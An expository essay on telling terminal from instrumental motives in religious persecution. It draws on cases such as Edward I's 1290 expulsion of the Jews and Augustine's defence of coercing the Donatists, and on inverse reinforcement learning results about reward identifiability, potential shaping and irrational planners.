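# Inferring Terminal versus Instrumental Motives from Historical Intolerance

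## Harm as an end, harm as a means, and why the two look alike

Religious persecution means harming people for what they believe or the community they belong to. It has included expulsions, confiscations, forced conversions, burnings and massacres. Historians can often establish with some confidence what persecutors did and to whom, but why they did it is harder to determine. Some may have wanted their rivals' suffering for its own sake. Others wanted land, safety or the favour of God, and hurt people to get it. Historians, judges and psychologists have reason to distinguish these motives, as do computer scientists who build programs that infer people's goals from their actions.

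In 1290, Edward I of England ordered all Jews to leave the kingdom by 1 November. He let them carry off cash and personal possessions but took their houses and the debts owed to them. Someone who knew only about the order and the seizure could explain his conduct in at least six ways.

| Motive | What the ruler wants for its own sake | What would make him call off the expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | The minority's ruin | A price he is unwilling to pay for it |
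| Greed | The land, or what it buys | A way to get the land while the minority stays |
| Fear | Safety from revolt | Proof that the minority is loyal, or too weak to rebel |
| Piety | The saving of souls | Mass conversion, or a new belief that exile saves nobody |
| Punishment | That wrongdoers get what they deserve | Proof that the minority did no wrong |
| Indifference | Some other project, such as a fortress on the site | An equally good site elsewhere |

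All six rulers sign the same order.

### Ends and means

The malicious ruler's hostility is terminal, because he values a rival's harm for its own sake and would choose it even if it gained him nothing else. The frightened ruler's hostility is instrumental, because he harms the minority only because he expects the harm to bring about something else he values. "Terminal value" is another name for intrinsic value, according to *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

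Philosophers of motivation distinguish the two by their position in a chain of desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how a desire and a belief combine to produce a further desire. Someone who wants an espresso, and believes that the best place to get one is on Main Street, comes to want to go to Main Street, and that second desire is instrumental. Some desires have to start these chains, or the chains would run in a circle or go on forever, and those are a person's ultimate desires. We can look for them by repeatedly asking "What's good about that?", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) does with the goodness of helping people in need, until the only answer left is that it just is good. If asked why he wants the minority gone, the ruler may say that he needs their fields to pay his soldiers,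 or he may say that he wants the minority to suffer and give no further reason.

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer drew a similar distinction. According to Hassan (2025), in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang*, he held that egoism harms others as a means to advantage, while malice takes their suffering as its end. He gave malice the maxim "Harm everyone to the extent that you can". One objection is that the malicious man enjoys himself, which would make him an egoist too. Hassan replies with an argument that goes back to Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, that nobody takes pleasure in another person's pain without some prior interest in that pain, so the pleasure is a by-product of getting what he wanted. This answers part of the objection, but a ruler who would be just as content with a drug that gave him the same pleasure would still be an egoist. The Stanford Encyclopedia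 of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* calls it a "harder" question whether anyone ever has an ultimate desire that another person be harmed.

Terminal hostility can be calm and planned. Psychologists long used "hostile aggression" for harm that was impulsive, angry and aimed at hurting the victim, and "instrumental aggression" for harm that was planned and aimed at something else. *Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) separates an aggressor's goal from whether the act is angry or planned. It defines all aggression as intending harm as an immediate goal, but distinguishes aggressors by their ultimate goals. A robber typically wants money, while someone who commits an assault typically wants the victim hurt. An expulsion organized with inventories and deadlines is therefore only weak evidence against hatred, and a furious mob may be motivated by loot.

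A persecutor's willingness to persecute at a loss to himself does not prove that he wanted the harm itself. His ultimate desire may be to obey God. A ruler who believes that God has commanded an expulsion may carry it out even if it ruins his treasury and he feels sorry for the people he expels.

### Cases that sit badly in either box

To want something intrinsically is to want it at least partly for its own sake, so a person can want the same thing both intrinsically and as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. Similarly, a ruler may want to expel a minority both because he hates them and because he wants their land. Asking whether he would do it for nothing is a harder test to apply than it looks, because expelling them means losing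 their taxes. Suppose he dislikes them enough to expel them if it were free, but not enough to give up their taxes unless he also gains their land. Without the land, he would let them stay, even though his dislike is terminal.

The ruler may also want a kingdom of a single faith for its own sake. The minority's absence would then be part of what he wants, just as holding one's tongue at a noisy neighbour is an instance of being civil, not merely a means to it. Philosophers call a wish of this sort a realizer desire. It is not a wish for the minority to suffer, and it could be satisfied if they all converted.

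Punishment is even harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) defines retributivists as holding that imposing deserved punishment is right or good in itself, whatever further good might come of it. A ruler who expels a minority because he believes they have committed murder may seek no further gain, and in that respect he resembles the malicious ruler. But his wish to punish them depends on their guilt, so he should stop at a proportionate penalty and drop the matter if the charge turns out to be false. The philosopher Robert Nozick added that revenge involves pleasure in another's suffering, while retribution involves either no particular feeling or pleasure at justice being done.

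Even retributivists leave some doubt about what they value. The legal scholar Mitchell Berman reads one leading version, Michael Moore's, as the view that the wrongdoer's suffering is the good and punishment is only the means to it. People can also easily present malice as justice, as Schopenhauer saw. An accusation in the decree is therefore weak evidence of the ruler's motive. The ruler's response to evidence of innocence would be better evidence, and so would the scope of the order. If the order covers infants, it is hard to explain as deserved punishment, unless the ruler believed in inherited guilt.

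Harm can also be a side effect, which the ruler foresees and accepts but does not use. *Doctrine of Double Effect*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard example of two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber hits a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. The greedy ruler resembles both. Taking the minority's land enriches him, so that harm is instrumental. Some of the people Edward expelled drowned in autumn storms in the Channel. If Edward was motivated by greed, their deaths were a side effect, because he gained nothing from them. Philosophers have no agreed way of deciding when a harm is so close to someone's means that he must have intended it too. Observers are also more inclined to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.

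### Why the same conduct fits several motives

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits two or more explanations equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but the shopper may have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or some other combination. The expulsion order likewise rules out a ruler who valued the minority's presence above everything else, but it doesn't rule out any of the six explanations in the table.

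Uncertainty about the ruler's motive may be temporary. For example, a letter might turn up in which he told his treasurer that the minority could have stayed for a large enough payment. The uncertainty may also be permanent, if every act that anyone could have recorded fits both motives. A separating case, a situation in which two candidate motives predict different choices, helps to distinguish them. Suppose the ruler were offered the land on condition that its former owners stay on it as tenants. He would accept if he were merely greedy and refuse if he were malicious enough.

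The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades designing experiments to distinguish kindness as an end from kindness as a means. In one from 1981, students watched a woman called Elaine, who was working with the experimenters, pretend to receive electric shocks. They then had the chance to take her place. Some could leave at once if they declined, while others would have to go on watching. Batson also led some students to think that Elaine's values and interests were very like their own, to raise their empathy. If these students wanted only to end their own distress, those free to leave should have left. They helped whether or not they could leave, which is what we would expect if they cared about Elaine.

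That evidence is decisive only if the students expected to stop thinking about Elaine once they left. Those who felt for her may have expected to go on thinking about her, in which case leaving would not have been an escape and helping would still have been the selfish choice. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about physics in general. A hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show whether the hypothesis or one of those assumptions is wrong.

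Inferring a motive from an act requires other assumptions, mostly about the person's beliefs and options. According to the most widely held theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A ruler who believes that a minority poisons wells may order its expulsion out of concern for his other subjects. If a ruler wants the minority's land and can get it only by expelling them, his choice doesn't show whether he would have preferred a gentler way. The absence of cruelty is also ambiguous evidence of motive. Hassan notes, in setting out Schopenhauer's view, that Nero had the resources to do great harm, while other malicious people lack the opportunity or fear reprisal.

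### A vocabulary for choices

Computer scientists study the same problem with a model called a Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations that can arise), the actions an agent can take in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action according to how much the agent values it in itself. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in every state.

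The value of a state is the total reward that the agent expects from that state onward, including what it leads to. In symbols,

V(s) = r(s) + γ × (expected V of the next state),

where r(s) is the reward in state s and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. For a greedy ruler, a kingdom without the minority can have a high value and no reward at all, because the land comes next. For a malicious ruler the minority's ruin carries reward itself. With suitable numbers, both have the same best policy.

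People do not always take their best option, so many models assume softmax choice, in which the agent chooses better options more often than worse ones. The probability of an action a is proportional to exp(β × Q(a)), where Q(a) is the total reward the agent expects after taking a, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If β is 1 and two options differ in Q by one point, the agent takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time. If they differ by three points, it does so about 95 per cent of the time. A single odd choice may therefore be a mistake, but a long run of them is harder to explain that way.

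Bayes' rule turns such probabilities into a judgement about motive:

P(motive given the act) ∝ P(act given the motive) × P(motive).

We can infer motives from an act by multiplying how plausible each motive was beforehand by how probable the act would be under that motive, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. If an act is four times as probable under greed as under malice, even odds become four to one for greed. If it is equally probable under both, the odds don't change, no matter how many more acts of the same kind we observe.

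Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from observed behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the most basic form, which starts with a known environment and an agent's best policy and tries to work out what reward function would make that policy the best one. A historian seldom has a known environment, so she has to work out what the ruler thought would happen as well as what he wanted. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) observes that these methods generally assume information about the environment, and that inferring an agent's whole mental state from its policy alone would probably be computationally infeasible.

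### What turns on the answer

If the ruler's hostility is purely instrumental, he should stop harming the minority once the harm no longer benefits him. A neighbour who wants to protect the minority can buy the land for him, or guarantee his borders against revolt. If the hostility is terminal, these offers may achieve nothing, and the neighbour has to threaten the ruler with losses he won't accept or take away his power to persecute. If his motives are mixed, a bargain may hold only until he can persecute the minority with little loss to himself. An instrumental persecutor also endangers other groups, since he has no special quarrel with this minority and will turn on any group whose ruin benefits him.

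The answer also affects whether the wish to harm counts as one of the ruler's values. If the wish was terminal, an accurate list of his values has to include it, though one may still argue that it deserves no weight. If he wanted land or safety, that goes on the list instead, and the expulsion reflects a belief about how to get it, which may have been false.

Whether harm was an end or a means hardly matters for some uses of inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites its success in predicting the paths of vehicles and guiding self-driving cars. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the inferred preferences need not match a person's true intentions when the aim is only to imitate that person, but that the match is crucial for other purposes. A program that imitated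 the ruler would expel the minority under either account of his motives. If the land came up for sale, a program that tried to give him what he wanted would buy it if it had inferred greed, but would still expel the minority if it had inferred malice.

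## What behaviour alone can prove

Suppose that expelling a minority costs a ruler 3 units in lost taxes and soldiers' pay. Ruler A is purely greedy and values the minority's land at 10 and their ruin at 0. Ruler B is purely malicious and values their ruin at 10 and the land at 0. Ruler C values each at 5. Leaving the minority alone is worth 0 to all three.

| Situation | Ruler A | Ruler B | Ruler C |
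|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion costs 3 and brings the land | Expels, gaining 7 | Expels, gaining 7 | Expels, gaining 7 |
| The ruler can also buy the land for 2 | Buys, gaining 8 | Expels, gaining 7 | Expels, gaining 7 |
| The minority has no land | Tolerates, since expelling would lose 3 | Expels, gaining 7 | Expels, gaining 2 |
| The minority has no land and expulsion costs 6 | Tolerates, since expelling would lose 6 | Expels, gaining 4 | Tolerates, since expelling would lose 1 |

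If expulsion always brings the land, the three rulers behave identically, however many minorities they meet. An offer to sell the land distinguishes A from the others, because he can then get what he wants more cheaply and without expelling anyone. C wants the land too, but buying it would gain him only 3, since the minority would stay. A minority with no land also distinguishes A.

Rulers make mistakes, so a separating case shifts the odds but doesn't settle the matter. Under softmax choice with β = 1, A would expel a landless minority with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 5 per cent, and B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁷), or about 99.9 per cent. An expulsion therefore favours B over A by about 21 to 1. Turning down an offer of sale is weaker evidence, because A prefers buying by only one point. He would expel anyway about 27 per cent of the time, so an expulsion favours B over A by less than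 4 to 1. A purchase favours A over C by about 41 to 1 and A over B by nearly 6,000 to 1.

B and C are still hard to tell apart, because both expel the landless at a cost of 3. At a cost of 6, B would still expel them, but C would not, because their ruin is worth only 5 to him. One separating case can come close to ruling out a purely greedy motive, but measuring how much a ruler values the minority's ruin takes several cases with different costs. If he expels a landless minority at a cost of 3 and tolerates one at a cost of 6, their ruin is probably worth between 3 and 6 to him.

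How often a ruler expels is also informative in principle. At a cost of 3, C would expel a landless minority about 88 per cent of the time. But frequencies measure what he wants only relative to how erratic he is. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) points out that the scale of the rewards cannot be distinguished from the amount of noise in the choices. If a ruler cared twice as much about everything and his choices were twice as noisy, he would make each choice with the same probability as before. We need a known cost, in money or soldiers, to set the scale.

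These cases also distinguish only between the motives we thought to compare. Like B, a ruler moved by fear or piety would expel the landless, so we would need another case to tell the two apart.

### Why one policy fits many reward functions

Computer scientists have worked out how far this problem extends by asking whether enough data of a given kind would single out one reward function, a property called identifiability. They usually assume that the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly, so more data of that kind would not remove any uncertainty that remains.

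Stuart Russell observed in 1998 that behaviour does not determine rewards, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives two trivial examples. In the first, every act earns the same reward, so whatever a ruler does is optimal. In the second, the ruler gets a reward only for the acts he actually performs, which amounts to saying that he expels people because he likes expelling people.

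Softmax choice also has a trivial solution. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, setting the reward for each act equal to the logarithm of its probability always fits perfectly. For ruler C and the landless minority, this gives about −0.13 for expelling and −2.13 for tolerating. The difference of 2 equals C's gain from expelling, but the two values don't show that this gain is 5 for the minority's ruin minus 3 for the cost.

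Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell found a more troublesome ambiguity in 1999, which is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for going from state s to state s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The best policies stay the same because the extra terms cancel. The agent receives γΦ(s′) on entering a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, which is the same amount after discounting. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every plan from that state.

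Suppose that ruler A loses 3 by expelling the minority this year and gets the land, worth 10, next year, with a discount factor γ = 0.9. His total is −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. Now let the potential Φ be 10 for the state in which he holds the land and 0 everywhere else. The reward for expelling becomes −3 + 9 = 6, and the reward for holding the land becomes 10 − 10 = 0. The total is still 6 and A still expels the minority, but under the new reward function he values the expulsion for its own sake, rather than as a means of getting the land.

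*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that softmax choice doesn't remove this ambiguity. Shaping shifts the value of every act in a state by the same amount, and softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between those values. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with showing in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity in such models. Two reward functions for states and acts produce the same choice probabilities, in the same environment and with the same discount rate, exactly when they differ by a potential.

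Cao and colleagues state the result in a way that goes to the heart of the ruler's case. We can choose any value we like for each state, and there will be exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy. In symbols,

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses a in state s, and v(s) is the value we chose. They explain this by counting. With 100 states and two acts in each, the reward function consists of 200 numbers. The policy supplies only 100, because the two probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for the value of each state. Behaviour shows how attractive an act is overall, but not how much of the attraction lies in the act and how much in what follows from it.

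If a ruler always takes his best option, we learn even less. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function. A perfectly reliable ruler shows which act he prefers but not by how much, so his conduct fits many more reward functions than the conduct of a ruler who makes softmax errors. The extra information we get from those errors depends on their following the softmax formula exactly, which real people's errors are unlikely to do.

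### What a second environment adds

Skalse and colleagues count a kind of data as good enough for a given use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer. By this test, data on A's behaviour is good enough for imitating him in his own kingdom.

In some cases we can also say how much a person would lose by acting differently. Van der Laan and colleagues show that behaviour can identify the difference in value between two policies without identifying the reward function, because shaping changes both values by the same amount. If a treaty forbade A to expel the minority, he would lose 6 under either the original or the shaped reward function. A neighbour could therefore work out A's loss without knowing his motive.

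A reward function inferred from past behaviour can fail when circumstances change. A program that had learned "expelling earns 6, land earns 0" would wrongly predict that A would expel a landless minority. The shaping formula allows for the change, since Φ depends on where the expulsion leads, but a program that attaches the reward to the act alone assumes the old consequences still hold. If rewards depend on outcomes instead, past behaviour leaves some of them undetermined. When every expulsion so far has brought land, any reward we assign to expulsion without land is consistent with the record. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from behaviour in one environment may therefore be almost completely unconstrained in another where acts have different consequences.

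Observing people in the second environment as well can narrow down their reward function much further. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two softmax agents with the same reward function usually reveals it, up to a constant added to every reward, if the agents face different consequences or have different discount rates. The constant doesn't affect any choice. Each policy alone leaves one number per state undetermined, but both policies must fit the same reward for every act in every state, which normally fixes those numbers up to the constant. This fails when the two situations are too alike in structure. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying the reward this way when the agents differ only in their discount rates.

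Patience matters because an instrumental motive depends on a later gain. If A's discount factor were 0.2, the land he would get next year would be worth only 2 to him now, and he would not give up 3 to expel anyone. B gets what he wants as soon as the minority is ruined, so he expels them whether he is patient or not.

A single ruler can provide this variation as the end of his reign approaches. Cao and colleagues show that, if an agent's rewards stay constant up to a known end date and his actions have sufficiently varied effects, his changing behaviour identifies those rewards up to a constant. In the last year of his reign, A would stop expelling people because he would not live to enjoy their land, while B would continue. The theorem also requires us to know how much the agent values the final state. If A wants the land for his heirs, he will keep expelling people to the end, and anyone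 who assumed that he cared nothing for his heirs would mistake him for B.

Historians can seldom meet these conditions. Two kings who ruled in different circumstances may also have wanted different things. The theorem offers a partial check, because if no single reward function fits both policies, at least one of its assumptions must be false. Comparing two similar episodes doesn't help much either. Cao and colleagues warn that when the two environments barely differ in the relevant way, small errors in estimating the policies can produce large errors in the reward function.

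More evidence of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study reward functions that add up weighted features, such as land and ruin. They prove that doubling the number of observed histories roughly halves the squared error in the weights. But their measure of error counts each combination of weights only as far as the data bear on it. If land and ruin always come together, a longer record gives a more precise estimate of the sum of their weights, say 10, but can't show whether the weights are 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5.

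Comparisons between fragments of history would be more informative than acts are. Skalse and colleagues show that enough of these comparisons, with errors that follow a softmax rule, would determine the reward of everything that can happen. A fragment can end when the minority leaves, before the land changes hands, so the comparison excludes any later benefit. Complete histories always include the consequences, so comparing them leaves some potential shaping undetermined.

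### When the ruler may be irrational

All these results assume that we know how the agent chooses actions given what he wants, whether he picks the best option or makes softmax errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat a person as a reward function paired with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy that the pair produces.

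Any reward function then fits any policy, because we can pair it with a planner that produces that policy whatever the rewards are. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem to show that a program trying to serve such a person always risks a large loss. Whatever the program does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

One of their examples reverses the person's values. In it, a ruler values the minority's ruin at −10, so he wants them to flourish, but he always picks the option he values least. The two reversals always cancel, so he gives the same orders as B in every row of the table and in any other possible situation, which means no separating case can distinguish him from B.

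We cannot rule out the reversed story by preferring simpler ones, even though it seems absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this using a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing. Turning B into his reversed counterpart takes only two minus signs, so the reversed story is almost exactly as simple as the original. Some empty stories are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. In one, the ruler wants nothing and follows his policy regardless, which takes little more to describe than the policy itself.

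A realistic account of a person is probably longer than the reversed and empty stories, because it has to specify his biases as well as his desires. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account would have to include the size of each such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the realistic account is longer, and present this as a conjecture. They prove their results about the reversed and empty stories, assuming that the programming language can express simple operations such as negation briefly. Someone could devise a language in which the true account was the shortest, but would have to know the true account first.

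Simplicity can still help once we have settled how the agent plans. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) assumes softmax choice but allows the reward function to change over time, which adds ambiguity at every step. Its algorithm finds a sequence of reward functions that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the end, extending each period as far back as a single reward function can explain the behaviour. A historian does much the same when explaining a reign with one motive and adding a second only when the first fails. This gives the simplest explanation of the king's conduct, but his motives may have changed more often.

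### Do ordinary assumptions close the gap?

The reversed ruler may seem implausible because we know that people like land, dislike danger and usually try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge one another's motives and often agree. They infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

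The objection is right about the stranger possibilities. If we assume that people tend to choose what they think is better, we can rule out the reversed ruler and the ruler who wants nothing. Economists have gone further in settings where a stronger assumption is plausible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of people reading serialized fiction, which assumed that someone who stops reading gets nothing more from the story. That assumption let the researchers separate readers' enjoyment of the current episode from their hope of better ones. Another study assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances.

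Economists call an act an anchor when they assume its reward is known. Kang shows that one anchor in every state is enough to identify the whole reward function, given the policy, the discount rate and the consequences of each act. The choice probabilities show how much better or worse every other act is than the anchor, and the anchor's reward then determines the value of each state.

The obvious anchor for a ruler is to give doing nothing a reward of 0, but this can make a greedy ruler look malicious. Suppose that A has expelled the minority and now enjoys their land. He is doing nothing, and it is worth 10 to him. If we set that reward to 0, the method has to attribute the benefit to something else, and it assigns a reward of 6 to the expulsion itself. Kang calls such anchors a normalization and not a restriction, since they do not limit what behaviour the model can fit. *Dynamic Discrete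 Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls them "far from innocuous", because a false anchor gives the wrong rewards and possibly the wrong predictions while fitting the observed behaviour perfectly. The second judgement matters more for inferring motives.

Another common assumption is that people have accurate beliefs about the consequences of their acts. This is reasonable for a tennis player who has served thousands of times, but much less so for a ruler who thinks a minority poisons wells. If we assume he knew the wells were safe, we rule out fear before looking at the evidence, and malice will seem more likely than it should.

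Observers also differ in their assumptions about human nature. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

Even a shared and correct view of human nature doesn't settle why the ruler acted, because greed and malice are both ordinary human motives. Suppose we believe from long experience that greedy rulers are nine times as common as malicious ones. If the expulsion brought land, the odds remain nine to one for greed. If the minority had no land, the evidence favours malice over greed by 21 to 1, so the odds become a little over two to one for malice.

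## What persecutors wrote: religious intolerance in the archives

Persecutors often gave their reasons in sermons, laws, letters and trial records, so historians have more to go on than a ruler's orders. But most persecutors wanted to look good, and some may have deceived themselves. Historians therefore compare the motives persecutors professed with what they did, and look for conduct that those motives do not explain.

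### Locke's test of sincerity

John Locke made a comparison of this kind in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689). Persecutors said that they seized dissenters' property, starved them in prison and even killed them out of love, to save their souls. Locke wrote that he would believe this when he saw them treat their own friends the same way. St Paul had warned that fraud and adultery also keep people out of the kingdom of God, yet the zealots overlooked these sins in their own congregations while punishing people who lived innocently but disagreed about ceremonies or fine points of doctrine. Locke concluded that a man who behaves like this is aiming at "another kingdom" rather than the kingdom of God.

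How persecutors treat vice among their friends can help distinguish between two motives. Someone who wants to save souls should punish vice as well as dissent, while someone who wants a large and obedient church should care mainly about dissent. If the argument works, it discredits the motive that persecutors professed, but it doesn't show that they valued their victims' suffering. Locke himself thought that a man who compels worship without caring about morals wants "a numerous assembly joined in the same profession with himself". He may want that for its own sake or for the power it brings, but neither motive is terminal hostility.

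A persecutor could reply that heresy is worse than ordinary vice because it spreads. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas made this case in *Question 11. Heresy* of his *Summa Theologiae*. He argued that if princes execute forgers for corrupting money, they have more reason to execute heretics for corrupting the faith that gives life to the soul. He quoted St Jerome, who described the heretic Arius as a single spark in Alexandria that laid the whole earth waste because nobody put it out at once. Locke thought vice more contrary to salvation than conscientious dissent, but a persecutor's sincerity depends on what the persecutor believed. St Paul's warning doesn't settle the matter either. Locke named a few sins from Paul's list, ending with idolatry, but Augustine quoted more of it in *Letter 93* (408), including heresies alongside drunkenness.

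A persecutor could also reply that no ruler can punish everything. Aquinas held that rulers may tolerate some evils to avoid greater ones, and he cited Augustine's remark that abolishing prostitution would convulse the world with lust. The same concern for souls might therefore lead a ruler to leave brothels open and burn heretics. But this principle can excuse almost any pattern of enforcement. Aquinas also used it to explain why the Church had sometimes tolerated heretics and pagans when they were very numerous. It is a weaker excuse for ignoring vices that would have been easy to punish. A bishop who kept a notorious adulterer among his clergy, when he could have dismissed him without any disturbance, could not easily claim to be avoiding a greater evil.

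Jonas Proast, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), defended a milder kind of persecution. He agreed with Locke that force cannot produce belief, and that nobody sensible would believe that a man who watched his brother burn "with dry Eyes" cared about the brother's soul. But he thought moderate penalties could make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. Locke's test applies to this motive too. Proast believed most people take up their religion through education or admiration for others, and keep it without good reasons. A magistrate worried about that should also penalize careless members of his own church, and should leave alone a dissenter who has weighed the arguments and still disagrees.

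### Augustine and the Donatists

Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, defended religious coercion at length more than a thousand years before Locke. His opponents were the Donatists, Christians who had broken with the Catholic Church in a dispute over clergy accused of surrendering the scriptures to persecutors. The emperors made laws that fined the Donatists, exiled their clergy and gave their churches to the Catholics. In Letter 93, Augustine answered Vincentius, the bishop of a small Donatist offshoot, who objected to such laws.

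Augustine saw that similar acts can have different motives. Pharaoh and Moses both afflicted the Israelites, he wrote, but Pharaoh did it from lust for power and Moses from love. He suggested telling such motives apart by how much care a person takes, since a man who wants to kill doesn't care how he wounds, while a surgeon is careful with his lancet. If he was right, a persecutor's restraint is evidence about his motive.

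In *Letter 100* (409), Augustine asked the Roman governor of Africa not to execute Donatists, because he wanted them corrected and not killed. He made a similar request in *Letter 139* for men who had confessed to serious crimes. Had he wanted the Donatists dead, he would have had little reason to write these letters. But he also had practical reasons for leniency. He warned the governor that if the penalty was death, Catholics would stop bringing cases and the Donatists would attack them more boldly. In *Letter 139*, he mentioned that leniency would show Catholic clemency. He might have made the same requests if he cared only about his Church's safety and reputation.

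He had not always favoured coercion. An old handbook reproduced by the website Fish Eaters cites a letter of 392 in which he promised that the Catholic side would not appeal to people's fear of the civil power. By 408 he was writing that he had once worried about creating false Catholics, but that his colleagues had changed his mind by pointing to whole towns, including his own, that had become Catholic through fear of the laws and now detested the schism. Because the earlier letter survives, we don't have to take his word for what he used to think. If he valued coercion only for its results, we would expect him to change his mind on learning that it worked.

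This account calls for caution because the converts who thanked Augustine lived under the laws they were praising and may not have felt free to complain, and because Augustine had come round to a policy already in force. In *A Treatise Concerning the Correction of the Donatists*, he recalled that he and other bishops had planned to ask for fines only in districts where Donatists attacked Catholics, but the emperor banned the whole sect before their envoys could make the request. In the same work he admitted that many of the remaining Donatists had only pretended to convert, though he thought most of them came to believe in time.

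The Donatists accused the Catholics of wanting their property. Augustine replied that greed would have led to different behavior, because a greedy man doesn't want to share his possessions and would hardly force his rivals to join him and become part-owners. This is a good defense of an individual accused of wanting riches for himself, but it works less well for an institution, because the Catholic Church gained both the Donatists' buildings and new members. Augustine knew that people could use a law against the Donatists for different motives. In Letter 93, he condemned anyone who used it to persecute them out of malice or to take their property, which suggests that he thought some people did.

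### What an offer to spare the penitent shows

Locke also found it incredible that someone who truly desired another man's salvation would make him die in torment while still unconverted. Aquinas had justified executing heretics as a way to protect other people's salvation. He said the Church should warn a heretic twice and hand him over to the secular authorities for execution only when it no longer hoped for his conversion. A heretic who recanted for the first time did penance and kept his life, and he might get his old position back if he seemed sincere.

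An offer to spare heretics who recant is good evidence against pure malice, because a persecutor who wanted them to suffer would lose a victim whenever one recanted. But the offer doesn't show that he wanted to save souls, since a ruler who cared only about obedience would be just as pleased with a recantation. A public recantation would also suit someone who wanted to humiliate his opponents. Even a malicious persecutor might make the offer if he was confident that the prisoner would refuse.

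How the authorities treated people who recanted is more informative. Aquinas held that someone who recanted, relapsed and repented again should receive penance but still be executed. Locke's argument doesn't apply here, and the aim can't be conversion, since this heretic dies reconciled to the Church. Aquinas explained that the heretic might relapse again and infect others, and that other people would lapse more readily if they saw him escape punishment. He added that God knows who is sincere but the Church cannot, so it presumes that those who relapse are insincere. On this account the harm is instrumental, but Aquinas also wrote that heretics deserve death for their sin, which is a retributive reason.

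The choice of victims is also evidence of motive. Aquinas held that nobody may force Jews or pagans to believe, because belief depends on the will, but that rulers may compel heretics to keep a faith they once accepted, much as people must keep a vow. He also opposed baptizing Jewish children against their parents' wishes, though he accepted that the children's souls were in danger. A persecutor who hated outsiders would not have accepted these limits willingly, and one who would do anything to save souls would have baptized the children despite their parents' objections.

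### What a text can establish

Aquinas was setting out rules, and people who followed them may have had motives of their own. In *Motives, Intentions and the Interpretation of Texts* (1972), the historian Quentin Skinner separated an author's motive from his intention. The motive is what led him to write, such as ambition or fear. The intention is what he was doing in writing as he did, such as defending a law or mocking an opponent. Historians can often recover the intention by learning which arguments were current and how readers would have understood the words. The motive is harder to recover, since authors with different motives could have written the same text.

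Augustine told Vincentius that his letter would have been much shorter if he had written it with only Vincentius in mind. We can establish from the letter and the dispute around it that he was defending the imperial laws to a wider public, against the charge that Catholics were repaying evil with evil. We can also infer that he expected his readers to accept love for the Donatists as a justification, but this doesn't show that he loved them.

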